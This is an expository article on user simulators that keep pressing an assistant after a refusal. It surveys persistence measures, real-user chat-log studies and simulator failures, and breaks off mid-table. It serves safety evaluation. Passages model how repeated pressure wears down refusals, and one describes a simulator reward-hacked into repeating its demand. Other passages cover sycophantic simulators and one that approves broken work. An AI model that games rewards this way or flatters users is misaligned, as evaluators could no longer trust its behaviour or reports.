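# Training Simulated Users to Persist Realistically After a Refusal

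## What it means for a simulated user to persist

In user simulation, a computer program plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train a dialogue system without recruiting a person for every run. The program is called the *user simulator*, and the chatbot or agent it talks to is called the *assistant*. Both are now usually large language models.

Developers can also test an assistant by sending it single messages, running a fixed script, or paying people to play users. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) rejected all three for *VERA-MH*, a safety test for chatbots that people consult about their mental health. Single prompts miss what builds up over many turns, a script cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies, and asking people to act out a suicidal crisis is expensive and ethically doubtful. A simulator is cheap to run and can base its next message on what the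 assistant has written.

That advantage matters only if the simulated user reacts roughly as a person would, and refusals are a hard case. Assistants decline some requests outright and answer others with a *redirection*, an attempt to move the user to another topic, a safer alternative or outside help. A person may then drop the matter or come back to it five times. If the simulated user always drops it, the test covers very little beyond the assistant's first refusal.

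### How a simulated-user test runs

A test begins with instructions to the simulated user that the assistant never sees. They contain the *hidden goal*, which is what the simulated user wants, and often a persona, such as an age, a situation and a manner of speaking. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes policy experts specifying a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model generating the user's messages from that specification. The older model is a *prompted simulator*, an ordinary assistant model that is instructed to act as a user but gets no further training. A *trained simulator* is a model whose weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) developers have adjusted for playing users.

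*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulator a high-level statement of the user's goal without the details. Without a goal, the simulator can't be steered towards the task under test, but if the instructions spell out every detail, it mostly repeats them.

Then the two models take turns. The simulator reads its instructions and the conversation so far and writes one message, the assistant answers, and the cycle repeats. Some designs add steps between the assistant's answer and the simulator's next message. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded sessions with coding agents, a language model first judges the agent's latest work against each of the user's aims, then updates the status of those aims, and then writes the user's reply. The simulator also must not see information that a real user wouldn't have. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether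 chatbots keep to an assigned role, the simulator is instructed to keep pursuing its goal but receives only the assistant's replies, never the scores those replies earn.

A conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop marker or when the testing program cuts it off at a limit, which Belli and colleagues recommend setting at 30 turns. The difference matters for studying persistence because only a stop marker shows when the user gave up. If the user is still asking when the program reaches its limit, the transcript doesn't show whether they would have left on the next turn or gone on for another hour. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test environment for agents that work with images and software tools, has its graders treat a conversation that reached the message limit as ended by the framework, so that they don't blame the simulated user for it.

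The last part is the judge, which can be a simple program. In τ-bench, the customer-service test that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examine in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the assistant handles a flight booking or a retail order, and the score depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state. To assess whether the assistant behaved well, the judge is usually a third language model with a written rubric. Belli and colleagues give theirs a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, with the most serious harms first. Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests from Anthropic, also uses an "auditor" model to simulate the scenarios and a separate judge to score the transcripts.

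How much a simulated user's persistence lowers an assistant's score depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic's multi-turn tests count the share of conversations in which the assistant behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card, for its simulated conversations about mental health, reports the share of all assistant messages that stayed within policy. If an assistant holds firm nine times and gives way on the tenth, the whole conversation fails under the first rule, but nine of its ten messages still count as good under the second. A more persistent simulated user will therefore tend to lower the first kind of score much faster than the second.

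### What a user can do after a refusal

Suppose a patron asks a library's chatbot to renew a novel for two more weeks. The chatbot declines because someone else has reserved the book, and it offers the e-book instead. The patron writes, "I only have sixty pages left," and the chatbot repeats its offer. The patron replies, "That reservation must be a mistake. Check again." The chatbot checks and declines again. The patron writes, "This is absurd. I'm writing to the director." The chatbot gives the director's address, and the patron closes the chat.

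*Persistence* means continuing to pursue the same goal after a refusal or redirection, as the reader does in all three later messages. *Pushback* is a turn that doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on the user's own position. The demand to check again is a clear example. Together, the three messages are an *escalation* because the pressure grows with each turn. Closing the window is *abandonment*, which covers both leaving the conversation and dropping the goal.

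The reader had other options after the first refusal:

| Reaction | The reader's next move | Still pursuing the goal? | Pushback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Closes the window | No | No |
| Resend | Sends the first message again, unchanged | Yes | Weak: insists without a reason |
| Rephrase | Asks to keep the book "until the 20th" | Yes | Usually not |
| Justify | Mentions the sixty pages | Yes | Mild, if at all |
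| Argue | Calls the reservation a mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Change topic | Asks about Saturday opening hours | Not for now | No |
| Accept the alternative | Borrows the e-book | Depends on the goal | No |

The last row is hard to classify because taking the e-book fulfils the hidden goal if that goal was to finish the novel, but abandons it if the goal was to keep the paper copy. So how persistent a simulated user looks depends partly on how its private instructions are worded.

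Persistence and pushback can also occur without each other. The reader could write "fine, but it's a silly rule" and leave, which is pushback without persistence. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, has an example of persistence without pushback. Its simulated users sometimes start with a mistaken idea of what is causing a bug. When the agent disagrees and gives reasons, the user drops the idea and goes back to describing the symptoms, still wanting the bug fixed.

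Abandonment needs similar care, because the easiest thing to count is whether another message arrives. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a method for estimating from chat logs how refusals affect users, records whether the user sends anything after the assistant's first reply. On that measure, the reader who argues and the reader who asks about opening hours have both stayed. This suits a company worried about losing customers, but it cannot separate someone retrying the request from someone who has moved on to something else. *SWE-WhatIf* tracks the user's goal and marks it as abandoned when several turns pass without progress on it, even though the conversation continues.

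Users can also refuse what the assistant proposes. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user disclose suicidal thoughts and then turn down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. They use "persistence" to describe the chatbot, measured by how many refusals it received before it stopped suggesting help. They argue that a safety test should continue past the first referral, since many people decline it. The fixed script makes 17 chatbots comparable, but they acknowledge that it leaves out how real people soften their refusals, explain them, or take them back.

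Published rubrics for grading simulators differ on how much persistence a simulated user should show. For goal completion, *ARGUS* (2026) requires only that the user state the goal, under the rule "A Goal Unstated is a Goal Failed". A simulated shopper who asks to return some shoes and hears that the system is offline may then say goodbye, so a simulator with no persistence could pass. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) also requires steady work towards the goal "with appropriate persistence and adaptation". *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) sets an upper limit by discarding conversations in which the user is obstructive or excessively repetitive. The words "appropriate" and "excessively" leave the amount open. The obvious way to set it is to study how often, and in what manner, real people try again.

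### An illustration: how persistence changes a test result

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Let *f* be the probability that the assistant gives in on any one attempt, and let *q*, the *continuation rate*, be the probability that a user tries again after a refusal. Let *P* be the probability that the assistant gives in at some point in the conversation.

On the first attempt it gives way with probability *f*. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *f*, it refuses, and the user comes back with probability *q*. If the user does come back, both parties are where they started, and the chance of eventual success is *P* again. So

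P = f + (1 − f) q P

and therefore

P = f / (1 − (1 − f)q).

If an assistant gives way on 5% of attempts, *P* is 6% at *q* = 0.2, where one refused user in five tries again. It rises to 21% at *q* = 0.8 and 51% at *q* = 0.95. The assistant is the same in all three cases, but the user's average number of attempts increases from 1.2 to about ten.

An error of 0.1 in *q* hardly matters for a user who gives up easily, but it matters a lot for a persistent one. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.3 moves *P* from 6% to 7%, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 moves *P* from 26% to 51%. A developer who finds a simulator too compliant and tunes it to be stubborn can therefore double the apparent failure rate with a small overshoot. A *refusal budget*, which limits how many refusals (or how much frustration) a simulated user accepts before giving up, reduces this effect. With *q* at 0.95 and a maximum of ten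 attempts, *P* drops from 51% to 33%.

Averages can mislead here too. If half of all users have *q* = 0.2 and the other half have *q* = 0.95, the assistant gives way in about 29% of conversations. A simulator that gives every user the average rate, 0.575, would produce a figure of 11%. It would match average persistence but miss most of the failures, because those come mainly from the stubborn half.

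This assumes that attempts are independent and that *f* and *q* are the same every time, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Once an assistant has refused, its refusal is part of the conversation it reads before replying again, which may make it more likely to refuse, though long pressure may make it more likely to comply. Users get tired, or get annoyed and dig in. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which follows people's story-writing requests across conversations, gives a reason to doubt the assumption, since it finds that repeated requests fare differently in the same conversation than in a new one. The formula is a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, but it isn't suited to predicting a particular assistant's failure rate.

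Giving way is not always a failure. If the assistant refused a harmless request by mistake and answers once the user has explained, the user's persistence has corrected an error. Giving way to a deliberate attack is more clearly a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a strict test, which the model passes only if, with a budget of *n* attempts, it avoids unsafe assistance on all *n*.

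### Why an assistant model gives in, and what training can change

The easiest way to build a user simulator is to prompt an assistant model, but assistant models are poorly suited to the role. Their developers trained them to be agreeable, follow the other party's lead and accept reasonable suggestions, which redirections usually are. When the library's chatbot offers an e-book, an agreeable model playing the reader is inclined to reply "great, thank you". Early simulators in Belli and colleagues' work thanked the chatbot profusely and spent much of the conversation on pleasantries. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to please whoever they are talking to, even at the expense of their instructions. They describe the user as the pilot of the conversation, who needs "a certain stubbornness" about what they came for, whereas an assistant should be flexible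 when the conversation drifts. Simulators are more cooperative than people, but prompting them to be stubborn can make them exaggeratedly hostile.

Instead of writing a better prompt, developers can change the model through *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues its training on examples of the output they want. For a user simulator, the examples are messages that real people sent to chatbots, and the model learns to predict the person's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Naous and colleagues also mark where each real user stopped, so that the model learns when to end the conversation.

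In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes messages, and a fixed rule or another model gives each message or conversation a number, the *reward*. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a judge model compares the simulator's message with what a particular person would plausibly have written next, and lowers the reward if the message softens or escalates that person's likely response without good reason.

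A *discriminator* is a model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. Developers can reward the simulator when the discriminator classifies its messages as real, or they can keep the discriminator out of training and use it to test the finished simulator.

Any reward is open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a simulator rewarded only for not giving in can get the full reward by repeating its demand for thirty turns, whatever the assistant answers.

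## How real users react to a refusal, and how simulated users differ

Most of the evidence about real users comes from two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat holds 4.8 million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that people visit largely to compare models. In both collections, researchers can find a refusal and read what the user typed next, if anything.

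### How often assistants refuse

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked whether refusals explain users' complaints. They sampled 1,000 replies that users had praised, 1,000 that users had complained about, and 1,000 random replies from each of two collections, LMSYS and WildChat. About 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of the WildChat replies were refusals. The share hardly differed between the three groups, so refusals account for very little of the negative feedback in these logs.

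Models refuse some kinds of requests far more often than others. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* covers 275,635 story requests in WildChat, where models refused about 23% of the explicit ones but only 1.9% of the rest. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall refusal rate below 1%, because the explicit stories alone would account for some 27,600 refusals, about 1% of the 2.56 million prompts that the researchers screened for stories. The two teams used different samples and methods of detecting refusals, and the overall rate is only a rough figure.

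The continuation rate *q* is hard to estimate because refusals are rare. To estimate it to within five percentage points either way, a researcher needs up to about 385 refused users. If 1% of replies are refusals, finding that many users means searching about 38,500 replies, and comparing different kinds of refusal takes several times as many. Kireyev has a larger dataset, with refusal labels for 558,739 assistant messages in 354,127 conversations from both collections, but the measure used there does not distinguish a retry from a change of subject.

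### What people write next

Users often retry a request, whether or not the assistant refused it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies users' WildChat messages, leaving out opening requests. About 55% ask for something new, 36% retry the same request with some feedback on the last answer, 7% retry it without feedback, and fewer than 2% praise the answer. Retries therefore make up about 43% of follow-up messages. Hardly any of these can be reactions to a refusal, because refusals are too rare, so the typical persistent user already has an answer and wants a better one.

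*The Garden of Forking Prompts* provides the best available number for refusals in particular. Among sensitive story prompts, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were resends, meaning the same text sent again within two hours, apart from minor formatting. After a reply that was not a refusal, the share was 8%. The comparison is within users, so the difference can't be explained by stubborn people receiving more refusals. People also resend prompts that worked, to get another version of the story. If that habit carries over to refusals, the 8% baseline accounts for nearly half of the 17%.

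Using 17% as *q* in a simulator would be a mistake. The figure understates persistence because it leaves out everyone who reworded the request, added a reason or argued. It also overstates persistence because it is a share of the prompts people sent, and people who gave up after the refusal sent none. These numbers alone don't show which error is larger.

In the same data, resending makes some sense, since for the average user about 36% of these resends got an answer. People who try to trick the model tend to do so from the start rather than in reaction to a refusal. Of the first such attempts in each family of related prompts, 83.1% were in the very first prompt. A simulated user who asks innocently, is refused and then becomes a skilled attacker is therefore probably an unusual type, at least among people writing stories.

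Long runs of similar requests are also weak evidence that users are reacting to refusals, since most of the repetition seems to come from continued interest in the subject. Users revised their explicit stories more than their other ones, with families of prompts 1.78 times as large. In a stricter comparison of families that contained no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large.

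### What the logs miss

The most obvious gap in the logs is why people leave after a refusal. Logs record that no further message came, but not whether the person was offended, satisfied with the alternative, or interrupted.

Users who seem to give up after a refusal may also have opened a new conversation. Researchers usually treat one conversation as one episode, but *The Garden of Forking Prompts* found that when an earlier version of a story prompt could be identified, it was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. That figure covers every kind of edit, and the paper doesn't report retries after a refusal separately, but some users did retry in new conversations. Researchers who look only within single conversations will count those users as having given up. Linking conversations is difficult because WildChat identifies users by hashed IP addresses, and one person can appear under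 several. The paper's researchers merged addresses that had sent nearly identical prompts, which could also merge strangers who copied a prompt from the same forum.

A small formula shows how much these choices can matter. Let *s* be the share of refused users who send nothing more in that conversation, *r* the share of the others who keep pursuing the goal, and *c* the share of the silent ones who take the request to a new conversation. Then

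q = (1 − s) r + s c.

As an invented example, suppose *s* is 0.4, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.25. The true continuation rate is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. From the same log, a study of only the people who wrote again would correctly report 50%, while a study that counted everyone but followed only one thread would correctly report 30%.

WildChat probably attracted technically minded people, and perhaps people who wanted some anonymity for requests they expected a model to decline, though nobody can measure this skew because companies keep their own logs private. A few users also dominate the data. The median user in the story data revised one family of prompts and the most prolific revised 5,560, so a rate that weights every message equally may describe a handful of enthusiasts. The assistants are also dated, starting with GPT-3.5 in WildChat, and people may react differently to a current model that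 explains itself or offers an alternative.

### How people rate refusals

An experiment avoids part of this selection problem because the researchers decide who receives a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 American adults each read 18 questions with prepared answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, either with no explanation or with a short reason such as conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

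Bare refusals scored about 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 among people who saw two refusals, but only to 1.4 among people who saw four, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

The experiment collected ratings but could not measure retries, because participants could not write back to the assistant. A score of 1.2 could come from someone who would leave in disgust or from someone who would try five more times. The assistant also refused because it lacked knowledge, without suggesting that the request was improper. Designers of simulators can still learn from the experiment that a user's reaction depends on earlier refusals. An explanation that softens the second refusal may do little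 for the fourth, and a simulator with one fixed *q* cannot represent that change.

A refusal can also hurt by implying something about the user. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who used chatbots for mental health support described refusals as invalidating when the system had misread them. One had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age and was told to see a doctor. Another wanted the assistant to ask what a person means before refusing. These accounts don't show how often anyone tried again, but they suggest that users may persist by trying to correct a misunderstanding, which a count of resends would miss.

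### Comparing real and simulated next turns

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real conversations of at least four user turns with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Most of the simulators wrote far more than people did and praised the assistant much more often. With GPT-4o-mini playing the user, about 45% of the feedback labels would have to change category to match the real distribution, compared with about 7% for a simulator trained on WildChat. The study tells us little about giving up, because the researchers did not let simulators stop before the fourth turn and capped every conversation at ten turns.

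An overall distribution also can't show whether a simulator reacts to the right things. The most useful study of this is *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026), though it concerns disagreement more than refusal. Huang searched WildChat for conversations in which the user stated a position as their own and the assistant then challenged or explicitly endorsed it. Huang cut each conversation off after the assistant's reply and asked a simulator to write the user's next message or output a marker for no reply. The simulated and real messages are therefore reactions to the same text.

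Clear challenges are uncommon, so a program ranked candidates using word frequencies and kept the top 0.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then assigned the final labels without seeing what the user wrote next. This produced 868 challenges and 953 endorsements, one per conversation, from April 2023 to July 2025. Of these, 1,777 had both a real and a simulated reply. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read each reply on its own, without knowing who wrote it, and decided whether it was pushback.

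Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The *stance gap*, D, compares the two changes:

Δ(real) = 20.5 − 8.2 = 12.3 percentage points

Δ(simulated) = 27.1 − 27.1 = 0

D = Δ(simulated) − Δ(real) = −12.3 points, or −0.12

The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to −0.08. A negative D means the simulator adjusts its pushback less than people do, and here it doesn't adjust at all.

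The *level gap* uses the same four rates but compares the averages. Luna's average is 27.1% and the real users' is (20.5 + 8.2) / 2 = 14.35%, so the level gap is about +12.8 points. The level gap and D are independent. A simulator that pushed back after 30.5% of challenges and 18.2% of endorsements would push back ten points too often in both cases but have a D of zero. One that pushed back after 14.35% of each would have a level gap of zero but the same D as Luna, and a developer who checked only the average would approve it.

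Huang also tested a second GPT simulator and, on about 200 conversations each, three Claude models:

| Simulator | Real users: challenge / endorsement | Simulator: challenge / endorsement | D | Level gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% / 8.2% | 27.1% / 27.1% | −0.12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% / 7.9% | 33.8% / 25.6% | −0.04 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 33.0% | +0.05 | +26.1 |
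| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 43.4% / 23.6% | +0.08 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 13.5% / 7.1% | −0.05 | −5.0 |

Sonnet and Opus react to the assistant's stance about as much as people do, but they push back far too often. Sonnet disputes half of all challenges, while people dispute about a fifth. Haiku is the only simulated user that pushes back less than real users, and the sample is too small to tell whether the size of its reaction to stance differs from Luna's or from zero.

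Luna is also too agreeable, which partly explains why simulated users have that reputation despite all this pushback. It acknowledged what the assistant had said in 15.9% of its replies to challenges and 26.0% of its replies to endorsements, compared with 2.1% and 5.5% for real users. At least seven in ten real users who answered a challenge didn't dispute it, acknowledge it or claim that the assistant had misread them. They just carried on with whatever they wanted next. Between 6% and 10% of real users changed the topic, which the simulators never did, probably because of how Huang's prompt described the task.

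Luna also had a habit that is hard to classify. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, along the lines of "I meant ...". Only 5.7% of real replies did this. Huang's scheme counts these messages as *repair* and not as pushback, but some are insistence in disguise. Of 40 that Huang had another model read, 19 restated the demand in other words and 19 reinterpreted it, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned. If *f* is the fraction of repairs that are really pushback, then

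D = 0.148 f − 0.122,

where 0.148 is the extra repair that Luna shows after challenges, compared with endorsements, beyond what people show. With *f* between 0.3 and 0.5, D lies between −0.08 and −0.05. The gap closes completely only if more than four fifths of the repairs are pushback, so it probably exists but is smaller than the headline figure.

### Correcting facts is not the same as holding a position

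If Luna ignores whether the assistant agrees, something else must trigger its pushback. Huang had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct in each case, and this separated the replies much better:

| Assistant's reply | Real users push back | Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
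| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The strangest cases are in the last row, where the user says something wrong, the assistant agrees, and the simulated user then objects. In one conversation, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then restated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails. Huang had a model read 20 conversations of this type, and it found that Luna corrected the user's own claim in ten of them, while the real users never did.

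Roughly a quarter of the positions in each group were incorrect by the judge's standard, and Luna's high rates on those cases make its two overall rates equal. Luna behaves more like an expert checking the assistant's facts than like a person with a position to defend. Huang connects this with the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty well-informed people have imagining what it is like not to know.

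Among the challenges, "incorrect" often meant that an objection or a refusal was unwarranted, rather than that a fact was wrong. A simulator like Luna may therefore push hard against a mistaken refusal and give in to a justified one, though this is an inference, since Huang doesn't report refusals separately. That would be a problem for testing whether an assistant can hold firm, because the test needs a user who keeps asking when the refusal is justified.

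Huang tried two fixes. One added real replies to the prompt from the three most similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. Control runs used three random real replies instead. The examples taught the simulator how users talk but not when they object. Both kinds lowered Luna's pushback to about 24%, nearer the human level, but the difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements stayed at about zero (0.00 with matched examples and 0.02 with random ones).

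The other repair was a prompt instructing Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, this brought Δ for the simulator to 0.12, against 0.10 for real users. Nearly all of the change came from Luna pushing back less when the assistant agreed with it. Pushback against endorsements of wrong positions fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, still several times the human rate, while pushback against wrong challenges barely moved (53.7% to 52.0%). Because the prompt explicitly told Luna to react to agreement, the improvement may just be instruction-following. The share of cases in which Luna sent no reply also rose, from 3.5% to 13.1%.

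### How much weight Huang's numbers can bear

This study has a single author, and language models did nearly all the reading. No person labelled replies under Huang's definition of pushback, and the judge was the same model as one of the simulators and is related to Luna. When other models judged 100 of the conversations, D kept its sign with Claude Opus 5.5 but was +0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The main judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public human-labelled set. It also missed 4 of 20 short messages showing the behaviour at issue here, in which real users had simply re-sent a request that the assistant had challenged.

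The real rate of 20.5% applies to unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, between 8% and 10% of real users pushed back (uncertainty roughly 2% to 22%). Challenges and endorsements also passed through different filters and differ in topic and length, so they differ in more than the assistant's stance. In the largest batch that passed through a single filter, D shrank to −0.08. The correctness analysis was not planned in advance, and under Opus's new labels for 150 challenges, real users also pushed back more against incorrect challenges than correct ones (27% versus 14%).

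Some checks support the main result. D stayed near −0.12 after statistical adjustment. It was −0.15 with only one conversation per user, so the result isn't due to a few prolific writers. In a random subset of 300 conversations, counting people who left as not pushing back made it −0.17. The direction of Luna's error therefore seems fairly certain, but its exact size is less certain. The spread between the five simulators suggests that the stance gap should be measured again for each new model.

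### Customers who lose interest

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) looks at real people deciding whether to spend money, many of whom lose interest, whereas Huang's users disagree with an assistant about a claim. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations. Here the user declines what the agent proposes, rather than the other way around, but the study is directly relevant to how users abandon conversations and how easily simulated users accept a redirection.

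Chen stopped each conversation at three points (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages), gave the simulator the real history and a profile of the customer, and asked it for the customer's next message. A language model then rated the simulated message and the customer's real one on a scale from 0 to 4 (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering, deciding). Since the history and the judge are the same for both messages, any difference should come from the simulated customer.

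The simulator overstated interest by an average of only 0.09 of a step for people who eventually bought, but by 0.40 of a step for people who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Simulated non-buyers were "considering" more often (40.1% compared with 21.9%), but they were no more often about to buy (4.3% for both). Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. A simulator running on DeepSeek, a model from a different company, showed the same pattern.

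Simulated customers differed most from real ones after sales pressure. When the agent had just made a pitch, real customers were considering the offer 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. After a neutral question, there was almost no difference. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn that pitching works.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory, which shrank the overall error from +0.24 to −0.04. But the gap between the errors for non-buyers and buyers hardly moved, from 0.30 to 0.29, because all the simulated users had become cooler, including those who were about to pay. Huang's example prompts also moved the average towards the human figure without improving the targeting. Two studies with different models, languages and tasks don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that it is risky to tune *q* only until the average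 looks right.

The study's title slightly overstates what its design can show. The study tests only points where the real customer wrote a message, so it measures how unenthusiastic those messages were, but not when customers stopped replying. It also covers one service in one culture, where a polite "busy" may be a firm no, and no human checked the model's labels. However, unlike paid volunteers acting out a task, these customers were free not to want what was offered, which is rare in studies of simulated users.

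### When the goal changes after a refusal

A simulated user can also continue the conversation after a refusal but abandon the original goal. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) describes a session in which a real user wanted an Android app for free calls. The agent explained that it could not build an installable version, and the user answered "ok". In the replay, the simulated user first demanded a working app anyway. When the agent declined again, the simulated user asked for a calculator instead, and the agent built one.

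The simulated user gave up its goal after one retry and made up a different task, yet the session ended with a finished product. An evaluator who measured only conversation length or task completion would not notice the problem. This is a single example, and the refusal concerned the agent's abilities, not safety.

The researchers used this and other observed failures to test published methods for scoring simulated users. They damaged simulated users in ten ways, such as swapping the goal for a plausible alternative or ordering the user to approve broken work, and checked which methods gave the damaged versions lower marks. Three existing methods detected six, five and six of the ten kinds of damage, and two of the three missed the swapped goals. In one undamaged replay, a simulated user who had set out to build a video channel picked a different subject from the real person's and kept it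 through the choice of name and logo, but two existing scores still gave full marks for staying on goal.

Their own method compares each replay with the original session to check whether the simulated user kept the same goal, firm requirements and manner. It detected all ten kinds of damage but was weak at filtering individual replays. A threshold that let through 5% of damaged replays kept only 10% of undamaged ones. Across 351 real sessions, the one trained simulator in the comparison scored 61 out of 100 on this kind of faithfulness to the individual user, while five prompted simulators scored between 74 and 84.

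Some simulated users fail by giving in while staying in the conversation. One real user asked repeatedly for an image in 8K resolution, but the simulated version noticed that the file was much smaller, said it would do for now, and approved it. Another damaged condition makes simulated users too persistent. When a profile writer sees a person complain about a bad agent and records them as a dissatisfied type, the simulated user keeps complaining to a good agent. The assistant's behavior is part of the reason for a complaint, so treating the complaint as part of the user's character creates persistence that the person never had.

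Zhou, Hsu and colleagues guard against this with a measure much like Huang's. They calculate how much more often users respond negatively after the agent's work has produced an error than when it has not, then compare that difference between real and simulated users. The same calculation would give a stance gap for refusals if refusals replaced errors.

### Refusals on safety grounds

A search of research preprints found no study that compares real and simulated users' next turns after safety refusals. Such a study may exist, since the search was one targeted query and did not cover the wider web. Huang's challenges come closest, but they mix refusals with ordinary disagreement. The story data contain real reactions to refusals but no simulated ones.

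Results from other kinds of disagreement may not apply to refusals. A user who is told that their physics is wrong has an argument to answer, but when the assistant treats a request as dangerous, the user may feel accused or may have expected a refusal. The two groups are also likely to contain different people and ask about different subjects.

The logs would support a reasonable first comparison of real and simulated users. Identical story prompts sometimes got a refusal and sometimes an answer, so a researcher could compare how users reacted to each outcome while holding the request constant, then give a simulator the same histories. The researcher would have to follow users across threads and account for the order of attempts, because a person whose third try succeeds is no longer in the same mood as on the first.

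## Giving a simulated user a hidden goal and rules for answering refusals

The easiest way to change how a simulated user responds to a refusal is to rewrite its private instructions, which requires no logs of real users and no training. A developer can describe the goal more fully or specify what kind of message the user sends after a refusal. Either approach can fail if the model playing the user loses track of the conversation, which is a common problem.

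### What the instructions contain

For the library patron who wants to renew a novel, the instructions might look like this (the example is invented):

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the paper copy until the 20th |
| Reason | Sixty pages left, and screens are tiring to read |
| What to reveal, and when | Ask for the renewal first; give the reason only if the chatbot declines |
| Success | The chatbot confirms a later date; the e-book does not count |
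| After a refusal | Try twice more, then leave |

The reason lets the patron respond to a refusal without just repeating the request. The definition of success specifies in advance whether accepting the e-book counts as meeting the goal or giving up. The last row is a small refusal budget.

Published designs have similar parts under other names. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* divides a goal into tasks, requirements, preferences, facts about the user, and *policies*, which are rules of conduct such as revealing little about oneself. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) tell their simulator to give only the information the current step needs and to produce a stop marker once every task has succeeded.

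### Why a goal alone does not produce persistence

A simulator can have a clear goal in its prompt and still abandon it as soon as it is politely offered an alternative. In one example from *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, a simulated shopper accepts a refund in store credit, contrary to its instructions. The researchers read about 50 conversations in which small models played the user and sorted the failures. In 33% the simulator confused or forgot parts of the goal, in 23% it contradicted them, and in 21% it ended the conversation too early or failed to end it. In another 11% it focused too much on one part of the goal. Some of those simulated users kept pursuing something unattainable and never got to the rest of their list, so persistence can also be a failure to follow the goal.

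On τ-bench's airline scenarios, five prompted simulators completed or adequately attempted 94% to 98% of their tasks but followed only 41% to 66% of their policies, or rules of conduct. An instruction such as "don't accept the first refusal" is a policy, so it belongs to the part of the prompt these models followed least reliably. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a single lapse counts as breaking the policy for the whole conversation. Human annotators also agreed with the automatic scoring of policies only 73% of the time, less than for any other part of the goal.

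The high task scores don't show persistence either. A task counts as a success if the user made a "sufficient attempt" but something outside their control kept them from completing it, so a single request may be enough, as under the rule in *ARGUS*.

### When giving up is really forgetting

Teja and colleagues built 500 travel-booking tasks in which the simulated user must keep trying. A typical goal is about 900 words long. It might require the user to ask for a hotel room on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, then request trains hour by hour, switching to a taxi if every train is full. A script determines which requests fail, and completing the sequence takes 11 to 38 requests. The simulated user succeeds only if it makes every request in the given order, with the right details and nothing extra at the end.

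The researchers ran the simulator on the open model Qwen3 235B and changed only how the assistant worded its replies. The table gives the share of workflows completed correctly, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the history tracking described below.

| What the assistant's reply contains | Ordinary prompt | With history tracking |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
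| Only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| The details of the latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |
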